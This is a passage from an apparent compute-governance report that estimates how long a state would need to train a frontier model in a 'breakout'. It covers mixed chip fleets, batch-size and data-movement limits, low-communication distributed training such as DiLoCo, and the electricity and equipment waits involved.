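Older chips may not support the smaller number formats. The A800, like the A100, lacks 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so software has to convert the numbers first, according to *Automatic Model-Hardware Co-Adaptation for Heterogeneous AI Accelerators* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes the same problem with 4-bit numbers on older AMD chips. The fact that a model is stored in 4 bits is poor evidence that it was trained in 4 bits, because developers can compress a model after training, as Reflection did with Beam.

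### Mixing different chips

If a run divides its work equally among chips of different speeds, their total in H100-equivalents overstates how fast it will go, because every chip has to keep pace with the slowest. Suppose the state's 500,000 H100-equivalents are 400,000 H100s and 312,500 A100s, each counted as 0.32 of an H100. With the work divided equally, all 712,500 chips would run at the speed of an A100, which is equivalent to only 228,000 H100s. The run would take 635 days, compared with 362 days using the H100s alone.

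Software can reduce this loss by giving slower chips less to do. *Zorse* (2025) describes a planner that sorts GPUs into groups, tests their speed and connections, and gives each group a suitable part of the model. If the planner worked perfectly, the run would take 289 days again, so using the A100s could save at most 73 days.

Combining Nvidia and Huawei chips would be harder, since they use different software and can produce slightly different results. When Liu and colleagues compared hardware platforms before a large run, the same model trained differently on each. They traced this to an inconsistent setting and fixed it before starting the run. A state with both kinds of chip might prefer to train the model on one and run it for users on the other.

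### Why more chips eventually stop helping

Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so chips cannot work on all the steps at once. They can process a larger batch in each step, which gives a more accurate estimate of how to change the weights and reduces the number of steps. But the benefit shrinks once the estimate is already good. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use this approximation from earlier research:

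improvement per step = maximum improvement ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

At the critical batch size, a step achieves half the maximum improvement. A batch four times as large achieves 80%, so the run needs 37.5% fewer steps but processes 2.5 times as much data. Four times as many chips would therefore make the run only 1.6 times as fast.

Each training step also takes a minimum time, because data has to pass through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 100 layers, each needing four multiplications in sequence, and a delay of at least 9 millionths of a second per multiplication, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. Under their assumptions, a dense model trained with 5×10^27 FLOP would train on about 129 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million. That is 32 million steps, which would take at least 32 hours even with unlimited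 chips.

Utilization would fall in training runs much larger than today's, because the chips would spend more of their time moving data. For a three-month run on H100s, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that it would drop noticeably at 2×10^28 FLOP for dense models and 7×10^28 for mixtures of experts. Above about 2×10^31 FLOP, no number of H100s could finish in three months. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* projected that frontier runs would reach these limits about three years after it was published. GPT-6 Astra, at just under 10^27 FLOP, is at about a twentieth of the lowest limit.

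The limits grow with the square of the time available, so they can be used to estimate the shortest efficient run for a given target. For 5×10^27 FLOP, this is about 45 days for a dense model, using 3.2 million H100s at 40% utilization, or 24 days for a mixture of experts, using 6 million. The illustrative state has far fewer chips than either run would need, so these limits should not slow it down. But the estimates are rough and ignore hardware failures. If the dense limit were a hundred times lower, the shortest efficient run would be 450 days, and the state's 289-day run would be too short to be efficient.

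Research on batch sizes suggests that the limits are more likely to be too low than too high. *Power Lines* (2025) cites a study in which the critical batch size was 22.91 × D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens. For 129 trillion tokens, this gives 98 million, about 25 times the batch that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed. A batch that large would raise the efficient limit about 600-fold. But the formula comes from a model with 302 million parameters, and the dense target model would have over 6 trillion. A new scaling law in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026), which treats the number of steps and the batch size separately, agrees with earlier findings on critical batch size.

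A state with chips to spare might accept low utilization to finish sooner. In simulations on H100s, *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) kept the batch the same and used more chips to shorten each step. Steps became 1.67 to 3.75 times faster, depending on the model's size. Dividing a 70-billion-parameter model among more chips gave no speedup beyond 3.75 times. The state described earlier, with ten million chips in crates, could face this trade-off. Its 29-day run on five million chips is shorter than the 45 days a dense model needs to train efficiently, so the run would probably take somewhat longer than 29 days unless the model was a mixture of experts.

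## Whether scattered chips can be joined in one training run

The calculation so far treats the illustrative state's 500,000 available H100-equivalents as a single cluster. If they are spread across several sites, the state needs either very fast links between them or a training method that requires less communication. The state could probably train the target model across ten large sites with a small or moderate delay. Training across a thousand small sites would probably take several times as long as training on one campus.

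### What chips exchange during training

Engineers divide training among chips in four main ways, and large runs combine them.

In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. At the end of each step, the groups average their gradients, which are the calculated adjustments to every weight. The gradients take up about as much space as the model, but the groups exchange them only once per step.

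Pipeline parallelism, the division by layers described earlier, sends each token's results from one group of chips to the next. A dense model with a trillion parameters might represent each token by 16,384 numbers of 2 bytes each. At 2×10^20 useful FLOP per second, the state's chips would process about 33 million tokens a second. A link between two sites in the pipeline would then have to carry about 8.7 terabits per second (Tbit/s) in each direction. The link's delay matters less than its capacity, because a group can work on other pieces of the batch while data is travelling.

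Tensor parallelism splits individual multiplications among several chips, which have to exchange and combine their partial results before the next multiplication can start. A model with 100 layers and four exchanges per layer needs 400 exchanges in sequence. Signals in optical fibre take 5 microseconds per kilometre, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, so placing the chips 1,000 km apart would add at least 2 seconds to each piece of the batch.

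Expert parallelism puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. In each layer with experts, every token's data has to travel to its experts and back. A model with 60 such layers and eight experts per token needs 960 transfers per token in the forward pass alone, compared with one at a pipeline boundary.

| Method | What the chips send | How often | Practical distance |
|---|---|---|---|
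| Tensor | Partial results of a multiplication | Several times per layer | Within a rack |
| Expert | Each token's data, to its experts and back | In every layer with experts | Within a building |
| Pipeline | Each token's data at the boundary between groups | Once in each direction | Between cities, with large links or compression |
| Data | Gradients for the whole model | Once per step or less | Between cities |

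Pipelines become easier to spread out as models grow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains that doubling a model's width doubles the data sent per token but quadruples the computation, so the chips spend relatively less time communicating. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes a looser way to distribute experts, in which machines exchange updates only sparsely. Sixteen separate GPUs trained a 2-billion-parameter model this way over the internet.

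### Bandwidth and the cost of waiting

One copy of the gradients of a trillion-parameter model, at 2 bytes each, is 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. The time to send it depends on the link:

At 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s): 16 ÷ 0.1 = 160 seconds

At 100 Tbit/s: 16 ÷ 100 = 0.16 seconds

Suppose that each training step takes 10 seconds of computation, so that the 289-day run has 2.5 million steps. If the chips stop work during every exchange, the run times are:

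| Link between sites | Synchronization | Waiting per step | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Tbit/s | Every step | 0.16 seconds | 294 days |
| 100 Gbit/s | Every step | 160 seconds | 4,919 days |
| 100 Gbit/s | Every 100 steps | 1.6 seconds on average | 336 days |

Synchronizing every 100 steps means one 160-second wait for every 1,000 seconds of computation. A model with ten trillion parameters would require sending ten times as much data, and if each step took the same time, the figure in the last row would become 752 days.

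The first two rows describe the same training method, so they would produce the same model. The third describes a different method, because the sites' copies of the model diverge for 99 steps before they synchronize.

### DiLoCo and its successors

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, is a method for combining copies that have drifted apart. Google DeepMind researchers introduced it in 2023. Each site takes a number of ordinary training steps on its own data, and then works out how far its weights have moved:

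site's change = shared weights at the start − site's weights now

The sites average their changes, use the result to update the shared weights, and all start again from those weights. This outer update has momentum, meaning it also moves partly in the direction of earlier updates. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), this produces much better models than simply averaging the weights.

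DiLoCo reduces the data sent, but each exchange still involves the whole model, and the chips wait for it to finish. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) had sites exchange one part of the model at a time, keep training while it travels, and send each number in 4 bits. In simulations of models with 1 to 100 billion parameters, links of 1 to 5 Gbit/s were enough to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, while ordinary data parallelism needed 100 to 300 Gbit/s.

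In the trillion-parameter example, sending 4 bits per number instead of 16 cuts each exchange from 160 seconds to 40. The run that synchronizes every 100 steps then takes 301 days instead of 336, even if the chips still wait for each exchange to finish.

Training during an exchange is harder to get right. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that when only this technique from Streaming DiLoCo was used on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training became unstable and failed within about 900 steps. Dividing the model into parts seems necessary for stability as well as for saving bandwidth.

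Some methods compress much further. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used one that sends only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position:

64 × 14 ÷ 4,096 = 0.22 bits per parameter

This is 146 times less than sending every number in 32 bits. The sites save whatever they do not send and add it to a later update, which probably explains why such heavy compression works. In Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo* tests, which used simpler compression, sending 4 bits per number raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by only 0.09%, but sending 2 bits raised it by 32%.

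Decoupled DiLoCo also lets sites work at different speeds. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to sites that have processed more data, and sends back the result. A site that breaks down misses some updates and rejoins later. A state with several generations of chips could benefit by using a different generation at each site. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, a run on two generations of Google's TPUs matched the quality of a run in which all the sites waited for each other, without the idle time.

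Sites can also join for part of a run. In one test, intermittently doubling the number of chips cut training time by 25%, while the same extra chips did not speed up training with ordinary data parallelism. A state could therefore borrow chips at night, when fewer people are using its AI services.

### The penalty in quality or computation

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic measurements in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of different sizes with two, four or eight DiLoCo copies, synchronizing every 30 steps, and compared them with models trained the ordinary way on the same amount of data. The table gives the difference in loss, where a positive number means DiLoCo did worse.

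| Model size (parameters) | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Removing a small difference in loss can take a much larger percentage increase in computation. Charles and colleagues fitted a law to ordinary training in which loss is proportional to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters, and computation grows with N². Removing a 1.1% penalty would therefore take about 26% more computation, and removing a 0.3% penalty about 6% more.

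Their law for DiLoCo also covers the number of copies, M:

loss = 19.226 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

The computation needed to reach the same loss grows in proportion to M^0.24, where M is the number of copies. Eight copies need 1.6 times as much computation as one, ten need 1.7 times and a thousand need 5.1 times. Epoch AI estimates from the same experiments that eight copies need 1.5 times as much and, by a naive extrapolation, that 10,000 need 6 times. The same extrapolation gives 1.6 times for ten and 3.8 times for a thousand.

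These factors may be too high for a frontier model, because the formula assumes the same percentage penalty at every model size, and the measured penalty mostly shrank as models grew. But the penalty may not keep shrinking. Charles and colleagues fitted a separate law for each number of copies, and these laws imply that four copies would match ordinary training at about 4 billion parameters. When they trained models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, four copies were still 0.2% and 0.3% worse.

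Newer methods have reduced the penalty for splitting training across copies of a model. In Google's 2026 tests, eight copies performed about as well as ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters. With a 2-billion-parameter model, sixteen copies did slightly worse, mainly on image tasks. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) finds that the penalty depends much more on the number of copies and the choice of optimizer (the rule for updating weights) than on the number of steps between exchanges. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) tests up to 128 copies. With eight copies, its better methods lower DiLoCo's loss by more than 2%. Some of these methods also improve ordinary training, so the gap between DiLoCo and ordinary training narrows by less than that.

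Dividing a run into copies also means that a broken chip interrupts one copy instead of the whole run. Google simulated a run on 600,000 chips that each failed once a year. Goodput, the share of computing time that went to useful training, was 94% with eight copies and 69% with ordinary training, even when the ordinary run could continue on fewer chips. The benefit was smaller with 150,000 simulated chips, where goodput rose from 88% to 98%. But Meta's chips in the Llama 3 run failed only about once every six years. At that rate, half a million chips would have as many failures as fewer than 90,000 in the simulation, so dividing the run would probably help less.

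### What developers have trained across several sites

The largest training runs over the internet are still very small by frontier standards. The last column gives their estimated training compute, calculated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10^23 |
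| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6×10^22 |

The illustrative state's chips could do as much computation as the Covenant-72B run in 40 minutes, and its target is about 10,000 times larger.

Covenant-72B was trained on up to about 20 groups of chips, typically eight Nvidia B200s each, connected over ordinary internet links. The groups trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. The figure was 82% for INTELLECT-1, a smaller model whose updates were compressed less. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens in an ordinary cluster. LLaMA-2-70B scored higher on some other tests. The two models were trained on different data, so the comparison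 doesn't show how much, if at all, training over the internet lowered Covenant-72B's scores.

Pluralis-8B was trained with pipeline parallelism, so no participant needed enough memory to hold the whole model. Its 330 machines were mostly consumer GPUs, and they joined and left throughout the 40-day run. *Agora* (2026) reports that they were 63% as efficient as a cluster of H100s.

These runs were small mainly because their organizers had few chips. In late 2025, the largest active network that Epoch AI found ran at 9×10^17 useful FLOP per second, less than 0.5% of the illustrative state's rate. Epoch AI expects internet projects to have more trouble gathering enough chips than sending data between them. A state would already have the chips, but it would be the first to use these methods on a run thousands of times larger than these.

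Large companies have better connections. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States using 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Training was more than 20 times as fast as it would have been with conventional synchronization. According to Epoch AI, Google also used ordinary data parallelism to train Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 km apart. Microsoft plans a network for training across distant regions. The Gemini run is evidence that a frontier model can be trained in several buildings, but the tests over longer distances used much less computation.

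### Epoch AI's plan for a frontier run

Epoch AI also worked out what it would take to connect distant sites well enough for ordinary data parallelism. Its hypothetical run uses 5×10^28 FLOP, ten times the illustrative target, and lasts 100 days. The chips are in 23 new data centres in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800 km ring of fibre.

The model has 72 trillion parameters, so one copy of its gradients is about 1.15 petabits (1,150 terabits). Each link carries 6 petabits per second:

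1.15 ÷ 6 = 0.19 seconds

Travel through the fibre adds 0.024 seconds, for a total of about 0.21 seconds. Each training step takes 4.8 seconds, so synchronization would add less than 5% to the run, or at most five days. Engineers could reduce this delay by starting to send gradients before the step has finished.

Each link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for building the data centres. It concludes that such a run is technically feasible, although companies would probably prefer a single campus if they could get enough power for it.

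The result depends heavily on the batch size. The 4.8-second step time is based on batches of 1.1 billion tokens, a size extrapolated from much smaller runs. The critical-batch formula given earlier produces 356 million tokens instead. Each step would then take 1.5 seconds, and synchronization would add 14% to that time. With the 63 million tokens DeepSeek used for V3, synchronization would add 79% to the step time. A state using batches that small would have to overlap communication with computation or use a method like DiLoCo.

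Building the network could also delay the start of training, even if the network is cheap, because the state would need permits, trenches and equipment along the whole route. If unused fibre already connected its large sites, it might only have to install switches.

### Why reinforcement learning tolerates distance better

Much of the chip time in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts at tasks for the developer to score. Each copy of the model can do this without exchanging gradients with the others. It only needs to receive new weights from time to time and send back text.

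The weights can also be slightly out of date. According to Epoch AI, developers often let sites generate attempts with a model two to five updates old. Suppose a trillion-parameter model is updated every ten minutes and a small site has a 10 Gbit/s connection. Downloading the 2 terabytes of weights would take about 27 minutes, so the site would be roughly three updates behind. The text the sites send back is much smaller. A million attempts of 32,000 tokens, at 4 bytes per token, come to 128 gigabytes, which a thousand such sites could upload in about a tenth of a second if each produced an equal share.

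Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. More than 800 machines took part, and the ones generating attempts did four times as much computation as those updating the weights. Pretraining cannot be split this way, because each site has to return an update to the model itself instead of a small amount of text.

### One campus, ten large sites or a thousand small ones

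Sceptics think scattered fleets are close to useless for frontier training. Ege Erdil, co-author of the study of data-movement limits discussed earlier, says in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that such training is almost impossible on a network of ordinary computers because the internet is too slow and unreliable. But the article adds that training across several small data centres might be possible. Much of the disagreement with Epoch AI's more optimistic analysis is therefore about what kind of fleet and network the state has.

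If all 500,000 H100-equivalents are on one campus, the run takes 289 days at the assumed 40% utilization. An agreement that gathered chips into monitored facilities, as Scher and colleagues propose, could leave a state with a fleet close to this one. Concentrating the chips would make them easier to watch but also quicker to use in a breakout.

Ten sites would have 50,000 H100-equivalents each. If the state could connect them with 100 Tbit/s links in a 3,000 km ring, ordinary data parallelism would take 294 days. With 100 Gbit/s links, it could use DiLoCo with 4-bit updates every 100 steps. Training would then take 301 days if ten copies of the model performed as well as one, or 518 days if they needed 1.7 times as much computation. Google's results with eight copies suggest a time closer to 301 days, but nobody has published a comparable test on a model near this size.

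A thousand sites would have 500 H100-equivalents each, which creates several problems:

- **Memory.** With the usual 4-byte numbers, the weights and the records that the optimizer keeps take 12 bytes per parameter. A trillion-parameter model therefore needs 12 terabytes, which fits in the 40 terabytes of memory on 500 H100s. A ten-trillion-parameter model does not fit.
- **Bandwidth.** Over a 10 Gbit/s connection, a site needs 400 seconds to send a 4-bit update and another 400 to receive the result. It could do this during the 1,000 seconds of training between exchanges, but only if overlapping works well.
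- **Combining updates.** In the Covenant-72B run, every group downloaded the updates of all the others. With a thousand sites and a trillion parameters, each site would have to download 27 terabytes per exchange, which takes about six hours at 10 Gbit/s. The state would need central servers to combine the updates first.
- **Number of copies.** A thousand copies would need 3.8 to 5.1 times as much computation as one, if the extrapolation holds. The run would take 1,113 to 1,472 days, even if communication caused no delay.

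The state could use fewer copies of the model, 50 in total, by splitting each one across a pipeline of 20 small sites. Training 50 copies needs 2.1 to 2.5 times as much computation, and a larger model would fit. If the pipelines were 63% as efficient as a normal cluster, as in the Pluralis run, training would take about 980 to 1,150 days. But each pipeline link would have to carry 175 Gbit/s without compression, so the data would also have to be compressed heavily.

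Very good fibre would remove most of the penalty even for a thousand sites. Each site could have about 200 of Nvidia's newer chips, with enough network ports to send 40 Tbit/s to each of two neighbours. If the ring joining the sites were 50,000 km long (an invented figure), exchanging gradients would take about 0.7 seconds per step and the run would last 309 days. At Epoch AI's price, burying that much fibre would cost about $2.7 billion. The state would also have to keep a thousand sites and their links working together for most of a year. Few states are likely to have built such a network for small data centres before a breakout.

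| Fleet | Connection and method | Run time | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One campus | Internal network | 289 days | 439 days |
| Ten sites | 100 Tbit/s, ordinary training | 294 days | 444 days |
| Ten sites | 100 Gbit/s, DiLoCo | 301–518 days | 451–668 days |
| A thousand sites | 10 Gbit/s, DiLoCo with full overlap | 1,113–1,472 days | 1,263–1,622 days |

Breakout time again includes 150 days of preparation and finishing work, and assumes that the links are ready by the time training starts.

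Most large fleets are probably a mixture of these. Capacity is concentrated in the 86 sites that Epoch AI tracks, which suggests that a major AI power has many of its chips in large data centres. It could leave the small sites out of pretraining and use them to serve users, which would free chips at the large ones.

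## Whether there is enough electric power to run the chips

Chips that are already running have electricity, so a state can use them for a training run without any new supply. Stored chips need a supply wherever the state installs them, and an ordinary customer in 2026 could wait years for the equipment to provide it. The delay that power adds to a breakout therefore depends mainly on how many chips are already running when the state decides to begin.

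### From one chip to a fleet

An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 to include the rest of the server, such as ordinary processors, switches and storage, and by 1.14 for cooling and electrical losses in the building:

700 × 1.82 × 1.14 = 1,452 watts

The 1.82 comes from Nvidia's peak figure of 10.2 kilowatts (kW) for a server with eight chips. SMC, a company that runs such servers, measured an average of 9.5 kW, which lowers the total to 1,354 watts per chip. A figure of 1.4 kW per H100 lies between the two totals and gives 1.4 gigawatts (GW) for the illustrative fleet of one million. The 500,000 chips in the training run would draw 0.7 GW and use 4.9 terawatt-hours over 289 days, about 1% of what the International Energy Agency (IEA, 2026) estimates data centres worldwide used in 2025.

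The electrical connection has to be larger than the average load, because cooling takes more power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes that a building's peak power is 1.2 times that of its computing equipment at the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times elsewhere. At 1.4 times, an H100 needs 1.78 kW. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* fits just under 30,000 eight-chip H200 servers into a 400-megawatt (MW) data centre, or about 1.7 kW per chip.

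Nvidia's newer chips need less power for the same computation, and Huawei's need more. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* compares Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a machine with 384 Ascend 910C chips, to a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. The Huawei machine is 1.7 times as fast but draws 559 kW, while the rack draws 145 kW. The table gives kilowatts per H100-equivalent, which is the same number as gigawatts per million H100-equivalents.

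| System | Computing equipment only | With average cooling (×1.14) | With peak cooling (×1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.27 | 1.45 | 1.78 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 1.13 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 1.86 | 2.12 | 2.61 |
| Huawei's Horinger site | 2.10 | 2.39 | 2.94 |

A million H100-equivalents of Huawei chips would therefore need 2 to 3 GW. The Horinger figure is Epoch AI's estimate of the site's power divided by its estimate of the computing capacity, so it has a wide margin of error, but it roughly agrees with the CloudMatrix specifications. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) puts the gap with Nvidia at 2.6 times, slightly more than the 2.3 times in the table. Huawei's next generation may not narrow the gap, since Epoch AI's projections for a later Horinger building with Ascend 950 chips imply 3.6 kW per H100-equivalent before cooling.

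The state described earlier, with ten million H100-equivalents in crates, would need 9 to 11 GW to run them if the chips were all GB200s. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW at full load.

### Why running chips are easier to use

A data centre that serves users already has a grid connection, cooling and usually backup generators. Switching it to training requires new software and perhaps changes to the network, but the chips keep the same power supply.

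The load may become less steady, however, because chips in a training run tend to calculate together and then pause together. According to the IEA, the load in AI data centres repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second, and half of capacity is 350 MW for the illustrative run. A site that has only served users might have to add batteries or adjust the training software to smooth these swings.

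Stored chips cannot run unless a power plant has output to spare and a transmission line can carry it. They also need transformers near the site to lower the voltage, switchgear (switches and circuit breakers) to cut off any part that develops a fault, and a building with enough cooling for that type of chip. Nvidia's Rubin chips, for example, cannot use air cooling, according to MUFG's *Inflection Point for AI Expansion Has Shifted to Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), which puts the construction time for suitable facilities at 24 months.

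Chips that are already running have power at their current sites, but they would lose it if the state moved them. If the state gathered 500,000 scattered chips on one new campus, that power would go unused and the campus would need a new supply. Training across ten existing sites would add only about five days if the network links between them were very good, so a state would probably not move chips that are already at large sites.

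### Waiting times in 2025 and 2026

The IEA puts the wait for a transformer at two to three years, for a gas turbine at around five, and for a grid connection at up to five to ten in many places. Estimates for transformers vary, partly because large ones take longer:

- Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest.
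- Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske, in *Mind the gap*, give a US average of 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, and 143 weeks for the transformers that connect power stations to the grid. Switchgear took 44 weeks.
- pv magazine (2026) cites analysts at PwC who put high-capacity units at up to four years.

Turbine makers are even further behind. By July 2026 GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 GW and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026). An executive at Mitsubishi Power described five-year delivery times in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). Siemens Energy had sold all its production until fiscal 2028, and its slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly, according to S&P Global.

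Suppose all 500,000 chips for the illustrative run are in crates, the state orders the missing item on the first day, and everything else is ready when that item arrives. The training run and finishing work then take another 319 days.

| Missing item | Wait | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| None (the usual preparation) | 120 days | 439 days |
| Switchgear | 44 weeks | 627 days |
| Power transformer, Rystad's minimum | 12 months | 684 days |
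| Power transformer, US average | 128 weeks | 1,215 days |
| Gas turbine | 5 years | 2,145 days |
| Grid connection | 5–10 years | 2,145–3,971 days |

A state with some chips already running would not wait this long. If half of the 500,000 chips were running and the other half needed a transformer, the state could train on the first half alone. That run would take 579 days and end on day 699, before the transformer arrived on day 896, so the stored chips would contribute nothing. Breakout would take 729 days.

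### Faster ways to get power

The best-known shortcut is xAI's use of portable gas turbines near its data centres in and around Memphis. E&E News' *Musk faces another lawsuit over data center power* reports that the first site ran on more than 30 turbines for over a year before it received a permit in July 2025. According to TechSpot's *EPA shuts down xAI's off-grid turbine loophole at Colossus data center*, the company relied on a local rule that let generators run for up to 364 days without a permit.

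xAI did the same on a larger scale for Colossus 2, its second Memphis data centre. By April 2026 it had 27 turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, with a capacity of up to 495 MW, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center (2026), whose lawyers are suing the company. Taft (2026), in *Musk's xAI Adds 19 New Gas Turbines Despite Ongoing Lawsuit*, reports that it added another 19, with more than 500 MW, between about mid-March and early May. The total is about 1 GW. If the 1.1 million or so H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 were all as efficient as GB200s, they would draw about the same amount on average.

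xAI's installation of 500 MW of turbines in about seven weeks, or roughly 10 MW a day, is strong evidence that a developer can power a fleet of this size without waiting for a new grid connection. But the seven weeks don't include the time xAI spent finding the turbines, and a state that began looking for them on the first day would be competing with other buyers. It would also need a gas pipeline with spare capacity. Because turbines break down and the load varies, the IEA calculates that reliable on-site gas power takes 30–70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand. Given the shortage of turbines, the IEA doubts that on-site gas is necessarily a faster route for data centres at scale.

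Batteries can smooth the swings in a training run's power use and supply the run for a few hours when the grid is short, but they can't replace generation because they have to be recharged. The IEA expects data centres worldwide to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030.

Old industrial sites can save more time, because a closed factory may still have its transmission line, substation and transformers. Data Center Frontier's *New IEA Report Contrasts Energy Bottlenecks with Opportunities for AI* describes developers looking for such sites. The state would still have to install cooling and probably adapt the building. If it split the illustrative run across ten sites, each would need about 70 MW on average, so it could use smaller factories.

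Some grid operators are also considering faster connections for customers who agree to reduce their power use when supplies are tight. A training run on these terms would lose little time if shortages were rare. If the run had to stop for 5% of the hours, it would take 304 days instead of 289, plus the time lost in restarting. The data centre's backup generators could keep it running for some of those hours.

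### What a government could speed up by order

A government can change rules and reassign equipment and grid connections much faster than it can increase production. It could exempt turbines from air-quality permits, connect its chosen sites first, requisition portable turbines, or close a factory and use its grid connection. It could also take transformers that manufacturers had nearly finished for other customers. Rystad expects nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes of new transformer manufacturing capacity in 2026. Each gigavolt-ampere of transformer capacity can carry roughly one gigawatt, so a 10 GW fleet would need about 5% of a year's output from the new factories at full production.

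Shortening the manufacturing process for transformers is much harder. Energy Storage Wire's *Eighty Weeks for a Transformer* says that the machines used to make them take two to four years to obtain.

Courts can also limit what a government does. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stated that even temporary turbines require permits, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. The civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI over the Southaven turbines. The Justice Department tried to end the case, but a judge rejected the attempt (Earthjustice, *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*, 2026). xAI also failed to have the case dismissed (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026). But the lawsuit had not stopped the company from adding turbines in the spring. A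 court case that takes a year may be too slow to affect a breakout of 439 days, and a government could invoke emergency powers that a company does not have.

### The United States and China

The United States has far more chips to power than China. Dividing the 30 GW for all chips sold up to the end of 2025 in proportion to Bogaart and colleagues' figures for computing capacity gives the United States about 22 GW and China about 3 GW. China's actual share is probably higher, because Huawei's chips are less energy-efficient.

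Some of the American chips may not have power yet. The American Public Power Association cites an estimate from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that all US data centres, including those without AI chips, have a capacity of about 24 GW in 2026. If AI chips use 22 GW, only about 2 GW is left for ordinary servers. Either many of the chips draw well below their rated power, or many are not yet running.

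The earlier calculation of installation delays implied that about 27% of a fast-growing stock of chips would be uninstalled at any time. The United States would therefore have to power about 6 GW of new chips to use its whole fleet, and China about 0.8 GW. Buildings and power connections for most of these chips are presumably on the way, since their owners bought them to use.

Demand for new power in the United States is outpacing construction. Developers planned to add 86 GW of generating capacity in 2026, according to Energy Storage Wire. In Texas alone, large customers had applied to connect more than 230 GW by January 2026, according to grid operator data cited by the IEA. The state's record peak demand is 85 GW. Many of those projects will never be built, so the applications overstate the shortage.

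China seems to have less difficulty supplying power. *US vs China*, an unofficial compilation of statistics, concludes that power limits the growth of American computing capacity in ways it does not limit China's. Patel and colleagues likewise contrast China's abundant power with the inefficiency of Huawei's machines. Both comparisons concern adding chips year after year. In a breakout with a fixed stock of chips, China's advantage would matter only for chips not yet installed, and it has fewer of those.

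### Diverting power from other users

MUFG, a bank, argues that energy now limits AI's expansion more than chips do. MUFG is describing companies that want to add chips while everyone else keeps their electricity. A government that wanted a model badly enough could take power from other users. The table compares the two fleets' power needs with peak demand in several places, using figures from the IEA for Texas and from Epoch AI for the rest.

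| Place | Peak demand | Share needed for 1.4 GW | Share needed for 10 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 85 GW | 2% | 12% |
| New York State | 31 GW | 5% | 32% |
| Netherlands | 19 GW | 7% | 53% |
| New Zealand | 7 GW | 20% | 143% |

If the chips needed 1.4 GW, a large country could probably free up the electricity by closing a few factories or asking the public to save power at peak times. If they needed 10 GW, a country the size of the Netherlands would have to cut off half of its other demand at peak times. The United States or China could spread the cuts over a much larger grid, but the public would notice them if the state made them all in one region.

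Diverting electricity from other customers may not provide a way to deliver it to the chips. Even if a million households used less power, a warehouse full of crated chips would still need a substation. The most useful customers to cut off are therefore large ones at a single site, especially other data centres, which also have cooling. A 10 GW fleet would need about two-fifths of Wood Mackenzie's figure for all US data centres, and many of those buildings could not cool the newest chips without being altered.

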